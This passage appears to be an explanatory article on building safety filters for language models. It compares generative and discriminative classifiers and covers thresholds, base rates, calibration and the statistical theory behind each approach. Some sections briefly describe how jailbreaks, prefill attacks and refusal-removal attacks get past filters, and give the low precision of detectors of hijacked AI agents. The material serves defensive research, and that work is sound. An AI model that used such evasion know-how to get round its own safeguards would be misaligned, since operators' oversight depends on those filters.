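# Generative and Discriminative Classifiers as Safety Filters for Language Models

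## Two ways to build a filter for harmful text

A safety filter is a classifier that flags or blocks harmful prompts to a language model or harmful replies from it. Chatbot operators use these filters in addition to safety training because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

A filter for harmful text can be a discriminative or a generative classifier. A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label, harmful or harmless, directly from the text. A generative classifier learns what harmful and harmless text each look like, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind a new text probably is. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trace the comparison back to a 1975 analysis by Efron. They note that discriminative models have dominated text classification since the arrival of transformers,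 the neural networks behind current language models, but that generative ones have tended to do better when labelled examples are scarce. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report that generative classifiers also depend less on shortcuts, which are features that go with the label in the training data but do not define it. Both advantages could help a safety filter, since examples of a new attack are few at first and attackers choose their own wording, but generative classifiers need more computation.

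### Where the filter sits and what its threshold does

A filter can check the prompt, the reply or both. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate tasks, writing p(y|x) for judging the user's prompt x alone and p(y|x, r) for judging the model's reply r with the prompt as context. *Llama Guard* (Meta's GenAI team, 2023) makes the same distinction. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the filter checks prompts for attempts to elicit an unsafe answer, and replies for content that delivers harmful information. Checking the prompt can save the computation needed to generate a reply, while checking the reply can catch a jailbreak whose prompt looked innocent. Most filters wait for the complete reply, but one version of Qwen3Guard scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears,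 so the operator can cut a reply off midway. From here on, x stands for whatever text the filter judges.

The filter produces a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful text and blocks more harmless text. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that the costs of the two errors settle where the threshold belongs. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is the cheaper choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds

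cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

An operator who thinks one missed harmful text is as bad as nine false alarms should block any text with at least a 0.1 probability of being harmful. This threshold works only if the filter's scores are accurate probabilities.

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) released two versions of a small Polish filter that, according to their paper *Bielik Guard*, differ only in the threshold for crime-related text. On 3,000 random user prompts, the old version flagged 110, 74 of them correctly, and the new one flagged 85, 66 of them correctly, as calculated from the paper's percentages. The new version therefore made 17 fewer false flags and eight fewer correct ones. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the old version caught 70 percent and the new one 56 percent.

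Some standard measures describe this trade:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 67 percent for the old Polish filter, 78 percent for the new one.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. (Wróbel and colleagues divide by all prompts instead, which changes little when harm is rare.)
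- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.
- AUROC is the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It does not depend on the threshold.

### Bayes' rule

Let y be the label. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of this exact text among all texts with that label. To get from there to a verdict it also needs the prior p(y), the probability of the label before anyone looks at the text. For a filter, the right prior is the base rate: the share of harmful items in the traffic. Bayes' rule combines them:

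p(harmful|x) = p(x|harmful) p(harmful) / [p(x|harmful) p(harmful) + p(x|harmless) p(harmless)]

The rule is easier to use in logarithms of odds, where it becomes a sum:

log-odds of harm = [log p(x|harmful) − log p(x|harmless)] + log [p(harmful) / p(harmless)]

The first bracket is the log-likelihood ratio, which contains all the evidence from the text. The other term depends only on the traffic.

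In the discriminative design that Kasa and colleagues test, a transformer turns the text into a vector, a linear layer turns the vector into one score per label, and a final step rescales the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct label on each example. Bielik Guard is built the same way, with a separate output for each of five kinds of harm. Such models never estimate how probable the text itself is.

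A generative classifier has to model how likely a text is under each class, and for a long time this was its weakness. Naive Bayes, the classic version for text, assumes that words are independent of one another once the class is known. Modern language models can model text without that assumption.

### Scoring a text with a language model

An autoregressive language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Li and colleagues turned one into a class-conditional language model with a small change. Ordinarily every training text begins with the same start token. They replaced it with a token for the text's class and then trained the model in the usual way, to predict what comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

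log p(x|y) = log p(x₁|y) + log p(x₂|x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y)

To classify a text, a generative classifier runs it through the model twice, once with the "harmful" token in front and once with the "harmless" token. Each time, it adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, without generating any new text. The difference between the two sums is the log-likelihood ratio, and each token contributes to it separately. In an invented text of four tokens, the contributions might be 0.1, 2.4, −0.3 and 3.8, for a total of 6. Words that are equally common in both classes contribute about zero.

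The method needs one forward pass (one run of the text through the network) per class. A plain harmful-or-harmless filter needs two passes, and a filter with 14 kinds of harm plus a safe class needs 15. The passes cannot reuse each other's computation, because the class token comes first and everything the network computes afterwards depends on it. An operator can run the passes in parallel to save time, but the total computation grows with the number of classes.

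Kasa and colleagues also test putting the label at the end of the text, which requires less computation because the model needs only one pass. They cite earlier work in which this version was more accurate on text like the training data. But the model learns p(x) and then p(y|x), so the step that produces the label is discriminative, and they call this version "pseudo-generative".

Much of the debate between the two approaches concerns what each training objective makes a model learn. A discriminative model can reach a low training loss using a few words that predict the label, after which training does little to teach it anything else. Li and colleagues argue that a generative model has to learn more than this because it must predict every token. But that means it must also learn about topic, grammar and spelling, which mostly have no bearing on harm. Kasa and colleagues point out that a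 model with limited capacity has to trade off learning these features against learning to detect harm.

### What the base rate does to a score

A text with a log-likelihood ratio of 6 is about 403 times as probable among harmful texts as among harmless ones (e⁶ ≈ 403). The probability that the text is harmful also depends on how common harmful texts are overall.

| Share of harmful items in the traffic | Log prior odds | Log-odds after reading the text | Probability of harm |
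|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 3.8 | 0.978 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |

If harmful and harmless texts are equally common, a text with this score is almost certainly harmful. But if one text in 1,000 is harmful, about seven in ten texts with this score are harmless.

The operator of a generative classifier can replace the prior directly. A discriminative classifier's output reflects the base rate of its training data, but the operator can correct it for a new prior. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives a formula that multiplies the probability of each label by its new prior divided by its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Elkan proves the equivalent result for two classes. Suppose 45 percent of the training texts were harmful, as in Bielik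 Guard's data, and the filter gives a text a 0.9 probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by the training odds of 0.82 gives a likelihood ratio of 11. If only 3 percent of real traffic is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.25.

So in principle both kinds of classifier contain a likelihood ratio, and they differ in how they estimate it. Both also require p(x|y) to be the same in deployment as in training. Only the proportions of the two classes may change, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as prior probability shift. This condition will often fail for safety filters. Wróbel and colleagues drew their training texts partly from social media and prefiltered them for dangerous categories, whereas the prompts in their test on real traffic were a random sample. An attacker who rewrites a request changes p(x|harmful) directly, and swapping the prior doesn't correct for that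 change in either kind of classifier.

Correcting a discriminative score also requires accurate probabilities. Classifiers are often overconfident, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) treats calibration as a necessary step before the correction. The correction also requires the new base rate, which Saerens and colleagues estimate from unlabelled traffic. Their method starts with a guess, uses it to correct all the scores, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. They trained a neural network on artificial data with equally common classes and tested it on data where one class made up 10 percent. The method estimated that share at 14.7 percent and raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, close to the 94.0 percent they got with the true figure. Ten percent was the rarest class they tried, and an error of 4.7 percentage points would be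 47 times a base rate of one in 1,000.

The mix of training examples affects the two kinds of classifier differently. A generative classifier learns each class separately, so adding more harmless examples in the same proportions changes little except the estimated prior, as Elkan observes of Bayesian methods in general. In a discriminative filter, the mix affects the verdicts. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made their model more permissive on borderline texts, although their later account of models trained on different mixes describes the opposite effect.

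Even a filter that does well in tests can also have low precision when harm is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. With a threshold aimed at 80 percent recall and attacks in 2 percent of cases, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one. With attacks in 0.1 percent of cases, precision was 0.004. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless case. At the 2 percent attack rate, it was 0.117 against ordinary harmless cases and 0.039 against difficult ones. This is a change in p(x|harmless), which adjusting the prior cannot correct. The data are records of agents' actions, not chat prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

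Benchmarks for harmful text tend to hide low precision because so many of their items are harmful. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish safety classifier, contrasts a benchmark in which 43.7 percent of items are harmful with Bielik Guard's real traffic, where only a few percent are. A filter that flags text freely can have a good F1 on the benchmark and very low precision in use. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had a precision of 11.4 percent on the real prompts. Filters ranked by F1 on one set may therefore rank differently on the other.

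### Calibration and worst groups

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the verdicts a filter gives with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues sort N predictions into M equal-width bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

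Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier has no gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. A bin whose predictions average 95 percent confidence but are right 80 percent of the time has a gap of 15 points.

A filter's ECE depends on the data used to measure it. A filter that is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of harmful and harmless text becomes badly overconfident about harm when harmful text is rare, as the table above implies. A low ECE also does not make a filter useful. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that calls every item harmless with 99.9 percent confidence has an ECE of zero but catches no harmful items.

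A filter with high average accuracy can also fail on a particular group of texts. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Groups are usually defined by the label and a feature that tends to accompany it. One of the datasets Li and colleagues use is a collection of photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. A standard discriminative classifier was right 92.4 percent of the time overall but 50.5 percent of the time on its worst group. For a safety filter, the worst group might be harmless texts that mention a topic common in harmful ones.

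### Other things that go by the name "generative"

In work on language models, "generative" often just means that a system produces text. Several filters produce text but don't model p(x|y), the probability of the text being judged given its class. A filter that models this probability is generative in the statistical sense, while one that assigns a probability to a verdict, or to anything else that comes after the text, is discriminative.

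Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, are the most common source of confusion between generative and discriminative classifiers. A typical guard model reads the text and writes "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues calculate the probability of each label by rescaling the model's scores for the possible label words to sum to one, which gives p(y|x). The Qwen Team calls the version of its filter that writes a verdict "Generative Qwen3Guard" to distinguish it from the version that scores a reply token by token, but both are discriminative.

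In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) build the detector into the chat model itself. They fine-tuned three open models to emit a special token, the red flag, while producing harmful text. For training, they inserted the token at a random position in each harmful answer. One part of the loss raises the token's probability at positions up to that point, and two others keep the rest of the model's output close to what it was before, both after the token and in harmless conversations. In use, the operator monitors the token's probability instead of waiting for the token to appear, and flags the reply when that probability passes a threshold, which was 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. Thresholds this low show that the token's probability is a score that rises with harm, not a literal probability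 of harm.

The tests used 159 harmful prompts and counted either a red flag or an ordinary refusal as a successful defence. By that measure, the method stopped nearly all attacks that put words into the start of the model's answer or that sampled many answers until one got through. An attack that removes the model's internal tendency to refuse defeated it on two of the three models, but that attack requires access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access can ignore the flag anyway. The filter thresholds the probability of a flag given the conversation so far, which has the discriminative form p(y|x). Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless call the approach "fundamentally generative rather than discriminative", because the token is part of the output and affects what the model writes next.

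The most deceptive resemblance is in Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, because their score is a difference of two log-probabilities, just like a log-likelihood ratio. They take an unmodified chat model and a user's prompt x, and compare how probable the model finds two kinds of opening for its answer: refusals along the lines of "Sorry, I cannot" and agreements along the lines of "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The score is

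s(x) = average log p(refusal opening|x) − average log p(agreement opening|x)

with the average taken over the tokens of each opening and then over the openings. A score above a fixed threshold means harmful. The prompt is on the right of the bar in both terms, so the method measures how inclined the model is to refuse x. How probable x itself would be among harmful prompts does not enter into it.

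That reversal makes the method fast. The openings come after the prompt, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse the intermediate results for every opening. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the check added 0.014 seconds with this reuse and 0.204 seconds without it. A generative classifier cannot reuse results this way, because its class token comes before the text.

Performance depends heavily on the choice of openings, which Yang and colleagues search for automatically using a few dozen example prompts. On the model Qwen3-8B, hand-written openings gave an AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing, and the search raised it to 0.840. With its best host model, Prefix Probing had an average F1 of 86.1 across five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, against 85.6 for the largest Qwen3Guard. On the one dataset aimed at jailbreaks, it had an F1 of 81.5, against 89.7 for Qwen3Guard.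 This may be because Prefix Probing measures only the model's inclination to refuse, which jailbreaks work by reducing.

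## Naive Bayes and logistic regression: the theory of when each wins

Statisticians compared generative and discriminative classifiers decades before today's language models, using classifiers simple enough to analyse exactly. These classifiers turn a text into n numbers, called features, such as a 1 or a 0 for each of 10,000 words depending on whether the text contains it. The text's score is a weighted sum of its features. A generative and a discriminative classifier can choose from the same weighted sums and still reach different verdicts, because they set the weights differently. The theory covers which method needs fewer labelled examples and which ends up more accurate.

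### One formula, two ways to set the weights

Logistic regression is the standard discriminative classifier of this kind. It assumes that

log-odds of harm = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Training searches for the values of b and the weights that make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible. The last layer of a transformer classifier such as Bielik Guard has the same form, with features that the rest of the network computes.

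Naive Bayes is the generative counterpart. Suppose word i appears in a share pᵢ of harmful texts and a share qᵢ of harmless ones. If a text contains the word, this adds log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to the log-likelihood ratio. If it doesn't, the word's absence adds log[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]. Since xᵢ is 1 for a text with the word and 0 for a text without it, a single expression covers both possibilities:

xᵢ log[pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))] + log[(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ)]

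Naive Bayes treats the words as independent within each class, so it sums these expressions over all n words and adds the log prior odds. The result is logistic regression's formula, where wᵢ = log[pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))] and b is the sum of the terms that do not depend on the text.

Naive Bayes sets each word's weight by counting how often the word appears in harmful and harmless training texts. If a word appears in 20 percent of the harmful texts and 2 percent of the harmless ones, its weight is the log of the odds ratio, log 12.25, or about 2.5, regardless of the other words. Logistic regression sets all the weights together, so each one depends on the rest. The difference matters when words tend to appear together. Suppose two words have the frequencies above and always appear as a pair. The pair is ten times as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones, but naive Bayes counts the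 evidence twice and arrives at a factor of 100. This kind of double counting is why naive Bayes is often overconfident. Logistic regression can avoid it by splitting the weight between the two words.

For features that are measurements instead of yes-or-no answers, the classic generative method is Gaussian discriminant analysis, which older papers call normal discriminant analysis. It fits one normal distribution to each class. In the version that matches logistic regression, harmful texts have mean μ₁, harmless texts have mean μ₀, and both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Up to a constant, the log-probability of x in a class with mean μ is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Subtracting the harmless version from the harmful one cancels the term that is quadratic in x, because Σ is the same in both, and leaves

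log-odds of harm = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + log[p(harmful) / p(harmless)]

This too is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) estimated from averages over the training data. If the features are independent within each class, Σ is diagonal and the method becomes naive Bayes for continuous features. If the two classes have different covariance matrices, the quadratic terms remain, and the matching discriminative method is logistic regression with squares and products of the features added.

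Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call two classifiers a generative-discriminative pair if they use the same family of models but fit it to different objectives. The generative classifier maximises the joint probability of the training texts and their labels, p(x, y). The discriminative one maximises the probability of the labels given the texts, p(y|x), or minimises the number of training errors.

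### What logistic regression loses when the normal model is true

If each class follows a normal distribution, Gaussian discriminant analysis uses data more efficiently than logistic regression. Efron (1975) compared the two by excess error, the gap between a method's error rate and the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. For both methods the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, so the ratio between the two approaches a constant. Efron found that logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, meaning it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to reach the same error rate.

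The loss depends on how far apart the classes are. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reproduce Efron's figures for two equally common classes. The last column here follows from the efficiency.

| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples it needs for every 100 that Gaussian discriminant analysis needs |
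|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 101 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 111 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 156 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 292 |

When the classes overlap heavily, logistic regression and Gaussian discriminant analysis perform almost equally well. When the classes are far apart, most training examples lie well on the correct side of the boundary, where they have little effect on logistic regression's weights. Gaussian discriminant analysis still uses every example to estimate the means and the covariance matrix.

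Even a low efficiency can mean a small difference in error. With five features, 100 training examples and class means three standard deviations apart, Lee and Wang's large-sample formula gives Gaussian discriminant analysis an error about 0.7 percentage points above the minimum of 6.7 percent, and logistic regression an error about 1.1 points above it. Both excesses grow with the number of features. Class imbalance widens the gap between the two methods when there are many features. If one class is nine times as common as the other, the efficiency at this distance falls from 0.64 to 0.51.

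Efron's comparison favours the generative method because the data satisfy all its assumptions. Real labels contain mistakes, and people often disagree about what counts as harmful. Michalek and Tripathi (1980) found that wrong labels and measurement errors typically make both logistic regression and normal discriminant analysis less efficient, but that logistic regression's relative efficiency improves.

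### Why naive Bayes needs fewer examples

Efron held the number of features, n, fixed and let the data grow. A filter that uses words as features may have more features than labelled examples, so we also need to know how many more examples a classifier needs as n grows. Ng and Jordan worked this out for naive Bayes and logistic regression. They argued against a common view that discriminative classifiers are almost always better, which they illustrated with Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without first modelling p(x|y).

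Vapnik's advice is right about asymptotic error, the error rate a method approaches as its training data grows without limit. Naive Bayes converges to a linear rule. Logistic regression, in the version that minimises training errors, converges to the linear rule with the lowest error, so its asymptotic error cannot be higher than that of naive Bayes. The two errors are equal if the features are independent within each class.

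Logistic regression needs on the order of n training examples to approach its asymptotic error, where n is the number of features. A linear rule with n free weights can fit almost any labelling of about n texts, including a random one, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence of accuracy on new texts until the number of training examples, m, is well above n. Ng and Jordan's bound on the excess over the asymptotic error is of order √((n/m) log(m/n)).

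Naive Bayes can get by with order log n. Its weights come from 2n frequencies, one for each word in each class. Suppose the rarer class has k training examples. By a standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, the chance that one estimated frequency is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2kt²). The chance that at least one of the 2n estimates is off by that much is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 4n e^(−2kt²). This sum stays below a small number δ if

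k ≥ log(4n/δ) / (2t²)

The number of features appears only inside the logarithm. Each added feature brings more estimates that could be bad, but each additional example reduces the bound on the probability of each bad estimate by the same factor.

Small errors in the estimated frequencies can still change verdicts, because the score adds up about n terms and their errors can accumulate. If each term is off by at most τ, the total is off by at most about τn. The verdict can then change only for texts whose ideal score is within about τn of zero, so Ng and Jordan need most scores to be farther from zero than that. They show that the average score grows in proportion to n if a fixed fraction of the features differ noticeably between the classes. The scores must also not spread too widely around their average, which holds if the features are independent within each class and can hold if they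 are moderately dependent. Ng and Jordan also assume that neither class is extremely rare and that no word is almost always present or almost always absent in either class.

The orders n and log n describe how the number of examples needed grows with the number of features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies n by 100 but only doubles log n. Both orders leave out constants, which can be large, so nine examples may not be enough for 10,000 features even though log n is about 9.2. By the inequality above, about 450 examples of the rarer class with 100 features, or about 680 with 10,000, are enough to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that every estimated frequency is within 0.1 of the truth.

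Ng and Jordan also explain why Efron found a smaller advantage for the generative method. Efron's version of Gaussian discriminant analysis estimates a full covariance matrix, whereas naive Bayes needs only the variance of each feature. The full matrix is not invertible with fewer than about n examples, so Efron's method cannot learn much faster than logistic regression.

### Do the two regimes exist?

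Ng and Jordan predicted from the two rates that naive Bayes would win with few examples, because it is already close to its asymptotic error. Logistic regression should overtake it once it has enough examples to approach its own, lower asymptotic error.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, such as voting records, breast cancer cases and handwritten digits. For each training set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes usually did better with little training data, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. They attribute the exceptions to datasets too small for logistic regression to catch up. Their logistic regression had no regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps most when data are scarce. Regularisation is now routine, so these experiments may overstate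 the early lead of naive Bayes.

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, doubted that the result applied to generative and discriminative classifiers in general. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, and logistic regression does not. The early lead of naive Bayes might therefore come from using a simpler model, even a wrong one, and not from modelling p(x|y) as such. (They also object that naive Bayes on yes-or-no features may not give a linear rule, but the derivation above shows that it does.)

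To examine this, Xue and Titterington reran the 15 datasets and added Gaussian discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix, which does not assume independence. With the original pairs, they saw two regimes in all eight datasets with continuous features but in only three of the seven with discrete ones. With the full matrix, they saw two regimes in six of the eight continuous datasets. This version still beat logistic regression on small training sets, but the two were about equal on larger ones. So a generative classifier can have an advantage on small training sets even without assuming independence, although the advantage of logistic regression on larger ones is less clear.

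Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 datasets. When the data matched the assumptions of a version of Gaussian discriminant analysis, that version did best at every training size they tried, so there was no crossover. On heavily skewed data, logistic regression generally did better, especially with more examples, and there was no convincing sign that the generative methods approached their limits faster. These datasets had only two features each, and n and log n barely differ when n is 2, so they cannot test how the number of training examples needed grows with n. But they suggest that the winner depends on how well the generative model fits, as well as on the amount of data. Xue and Titterington conclude that there is no general rule for choosing, and that the choice should depend on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(y|x) or of p(x, y).

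### When the model of the data is wrong

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data. Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, analyzed how misspecification affects each approach. They compared classifiers that use the same features and model and differ only in their training objective, which avoids Xue and Titterington's objection to the pairing.

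They measured log-loss, the average of −log p(y|x) for the correct label, which penalises badly wrong probabilities as well as wrong verdicts. The loss above the lowest achievable level has two parts. Approximation error would remain even with unlimited training data, and estimation error comes from having limited data.

If the model is correct, neither approach has approximation error, and generative training has lower estimation error in large samples. This is because discriminative training does not use the information that the texts themselves contain about the model's parameters. In Liang and Jordan's smallest example, with one binary feature and a binary label, generative training has three quarters of the estimation error of discriminative training on the same amount of data.

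If the model is wrong, the ranking reverses, and discriminative training does better on both kinds of error. With more data, it approaches the lowest log-loss the model can achieve. Generative training approaches the settings that best describe texts and labels together, which may not be the best ones for predicting labels. The estimation error also shrinks faster with discriminative training, in proportion to 1/m, while with generative training it generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Cutting this error to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as much data with discriminative training and about 100 times as much with generative training.

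These rates apply to very large samples. In the limit, even a tiny misspecification puts the discriminative classifier ahead, but Liang and Jordan expect a nearly correct generative model to keep its advantage at moderate sample sizes. They ran a simulation with four yes-or-no variables and 20,000 examples, and as they made the model gradually more wrong, error rose for both approaches but faster for generative training.

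Liang and Jordan then tested the theory on text by labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The model assumes that a word depends only on its own label, and that a label depends directly only on its neighbours, which is not true of English. After training on 38,000 newspaper sentences, the discriminative version labelled 95.6 percent of the test words correctly and the generative version 93.5 percent. They then used the trained generative model to produce artificial sentences, for which the model's assumptions were true by construction. After training on 1,000 of these and testing on another 1,000, the generative version labelled 89.8 percent of the words correctly and the discriminative version 87.9 percent. The ranking by log-loss also reversed between the real and artificial sentences.

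The theory predicts this reversal, but the artificial training set was also 38 times smaller, and that difference alone could have helped the generative version. Training both versions on 1,000 real sentences would have separated the two explanations.

### More than two classes, and features from pretrained networks

Classifiers today often use features from a large pretrained network. A developer can leave the network unchanged and train only a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, on its output. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, asked whether naive Bayes would need fewer examples in this role. They extended Ng and Jordan's theory to any fixed number of classes, which a filter with several categories of harm would require, and again found that naive Bayes needs on the order of log n examples and logistic regression on the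 order of n.

Ng and Jordan's proofs concern a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of training errors, which is impractical to compute. Zheng and colleagues also closed a gap in this theory by analysing the version people use, which maximises the probability of the correct labels.

Most of the assumptions resemble Ng and Jordan's. No class may be too rare, each feature must vary within each class, and the differences between any two classes must add up in proportion to n. The variance of the log-likelihood ratio must grow more slowly than n². The result for logistic regression also requires the best linear rule to have a log-loss close to that of the best classifier of any kind. Zheng and colleagues could not check this directly, but they cite theoretical work suggesting that a linear rule does well on features from pretrained networks.

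One test of the theory used seven pretrained vision models on two collections of small photographs, one with ten classes and one with 100. It used progressively smaller training sets and averaged the results over five random samples at each size. Naive Bayes approached its own asymptotic error faster in all 14 combinations of model and collection. But it beat logistic regression on small training sets and lost on larger ones in only about half of them, because learning faster does not help a classifier that levels off at a much higher error.

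The two regimes appeared more often with networks trained on labelled or captioned images than with networks trained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that features from labelled data vary more within each class and separate the classes better, both of which should speed up naive Bayes. Their measurements support this only weakly. The two networks that scored highest on their measure of variation were trained on images alone, and one of the networks trained on labels had the second-lowest class separation of the seven.

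The equivalent of this set-up in a safety filter is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. The image results suggest that, with few examples, a generative probe may do better than a discriminative one on some language models but not on others. However, the photographs were evenly split between classes, whereas examples of a new harm are rare.

### A filter with few examples of a new harm

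Suppose an operator has 50 examples of a new kind of harmful prompt and 50,000 harmless prompts. If Ng and Jordan's assumptions hold, naive Bayes should do better at first, and logistic regression may overtake it as more examples come in. The theory does not give the crossover point, which depends on the missing constants and on how badly the generative model fits. The 50,000 harmless prompts also help less than their number suggests, because in the derivation of the log n result, the size of the rarer class, here 50, limits how accurately naive Bayes can estimate its frequencies.

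Text breaks several of the assumptions. Words are not independent, because they come in phrases and their meaning depends on the words around them. For example, "kill the child process" is ordinary programming advice, though "kill" and "child" look alarming separately. Neither classifier can represent the phrase using only single words, but with enough data logistic regression finds the best weights available, while naive Bayes still uses weights derived from its false independence assumption. By Liang and Jordan's analysis, this should favour the discriminative classifier as the number of examples grows.

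The assumption that a fixed fraction of features is informative is also doubtful. A new harm may involve only a few dozen informative words out of 10,000. Enlarging the vocabulary then adds estimation errors but little evidence, so the scores no longer move away from zero as n grows. Accurate frequencies therefore no longer guarantee accurate verdicts, and the argument that log n examples are enough fails.

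Rare words cause a more practical problem. Naive Bayes usually adds a small number to every count, a step called smoothing, so that no estimated frequency is zero. Ng and Jordan added 1 in their experiments. Suppose the operator's data included 9,000 words that each appear in one harmless prompt in 10,000 and in none of the 50 harmful prompts. Adding 1 would give each word an estimated frequency of 1/52, or 1.9 percent, among harmful prompts. Under this model, a typical harmful prompt would contain about 173 of the words. A prompt with none of them would have its log-odds of harm reduced by about 174, so the filter would call practically every prompt harmless. Adding 0.01 instead of 1 would shrink the reduction to about 0.9. With so few examples, a minor setting such as the smoothing constant can matter more than the choice between generative and discriminative training.

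Like the correction for a new base rate, these results hold only if attackers do not change p(x|harmful).

A class-conditional language model does not need the independence assumption, so it should be less misspecified than naive Bayes, and discriminative classifiers should have a smaller advantage over it when data is plentiful. But the log n result does not carry over to it. Liang and Jordan point out that Ng and Jordan's proof depends on the fact that naive Bayes training splits into separate small problems, each with an exact solution. A neural language model fits all its parameters together. Liang and Jordan would still expect generative models without this property to have the usual advantages, but their proofs cover a family of simpler models and do not establish how many examples a neural network needs.

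## Transformers trained from scratch on nine text datasets

Researchers have compared generative and discriminative neural networks by training both on the same texts. Almost all of these texts are ordinary writing, such as news and reviews, and only one of the datasets below concerns harmful language.

### Earlier tests with recurrent networks

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and update an internal state after each word. The discriminative classifier averages these states and predicts the label from the average. The generative classifier is a class-conditional language model that predicts each word from the current state and a vector representing the class. The classes share one network in one version and have separate networks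 in another.

With full training sets of 115,000 to 1.4 million texts, the discriminative LSTM was more accurate on all six datasets. On average, it beat naive Bayes by 5.5 percentage points and the generative LSTM with separate networks by 3.4. Dropping naive Bayes's independence assumption therefore closed part of the gap, as the theory of misspecified models would suggest. But it did not help on DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia articles in 14 categories, where naive Bayes was right 96.0 percent of the time and neither generative LSTM exceeded 95.4 percent.

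Yogatama and colleagues then cut the training sets to between 5 and 1,000 examples per class. The generative LSTM with a shared network now did better in almost all cases on five of the six datasets. The exception was AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. These results match the two regimes that Ng and Jordan predicted for simpler classifiers.

Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, ran nearly the same comparison and found that the generative LSTM could also lose on the very smallest training sets. On Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, the discriminative LSTM was ahead with 10 and 40 examples in total. They also built an improved generative classifier with a latent variable c, a hidden category that nobody labels:

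p(x|y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x|c, y)

Here c takes 10 or 30 values, and the model learns during training what each one represents. On AG News, some values came to stand for verb tense, place names or sums of money, which vary within every topic. The table gives each generative classifier's accuracy minus the discriminative classifier's, in percentage points, calculated from Ding and Gimpel's results.

| Examples per class | AG News, standard | AG News, latent | DBpedia, standard | DBpedia, latent |
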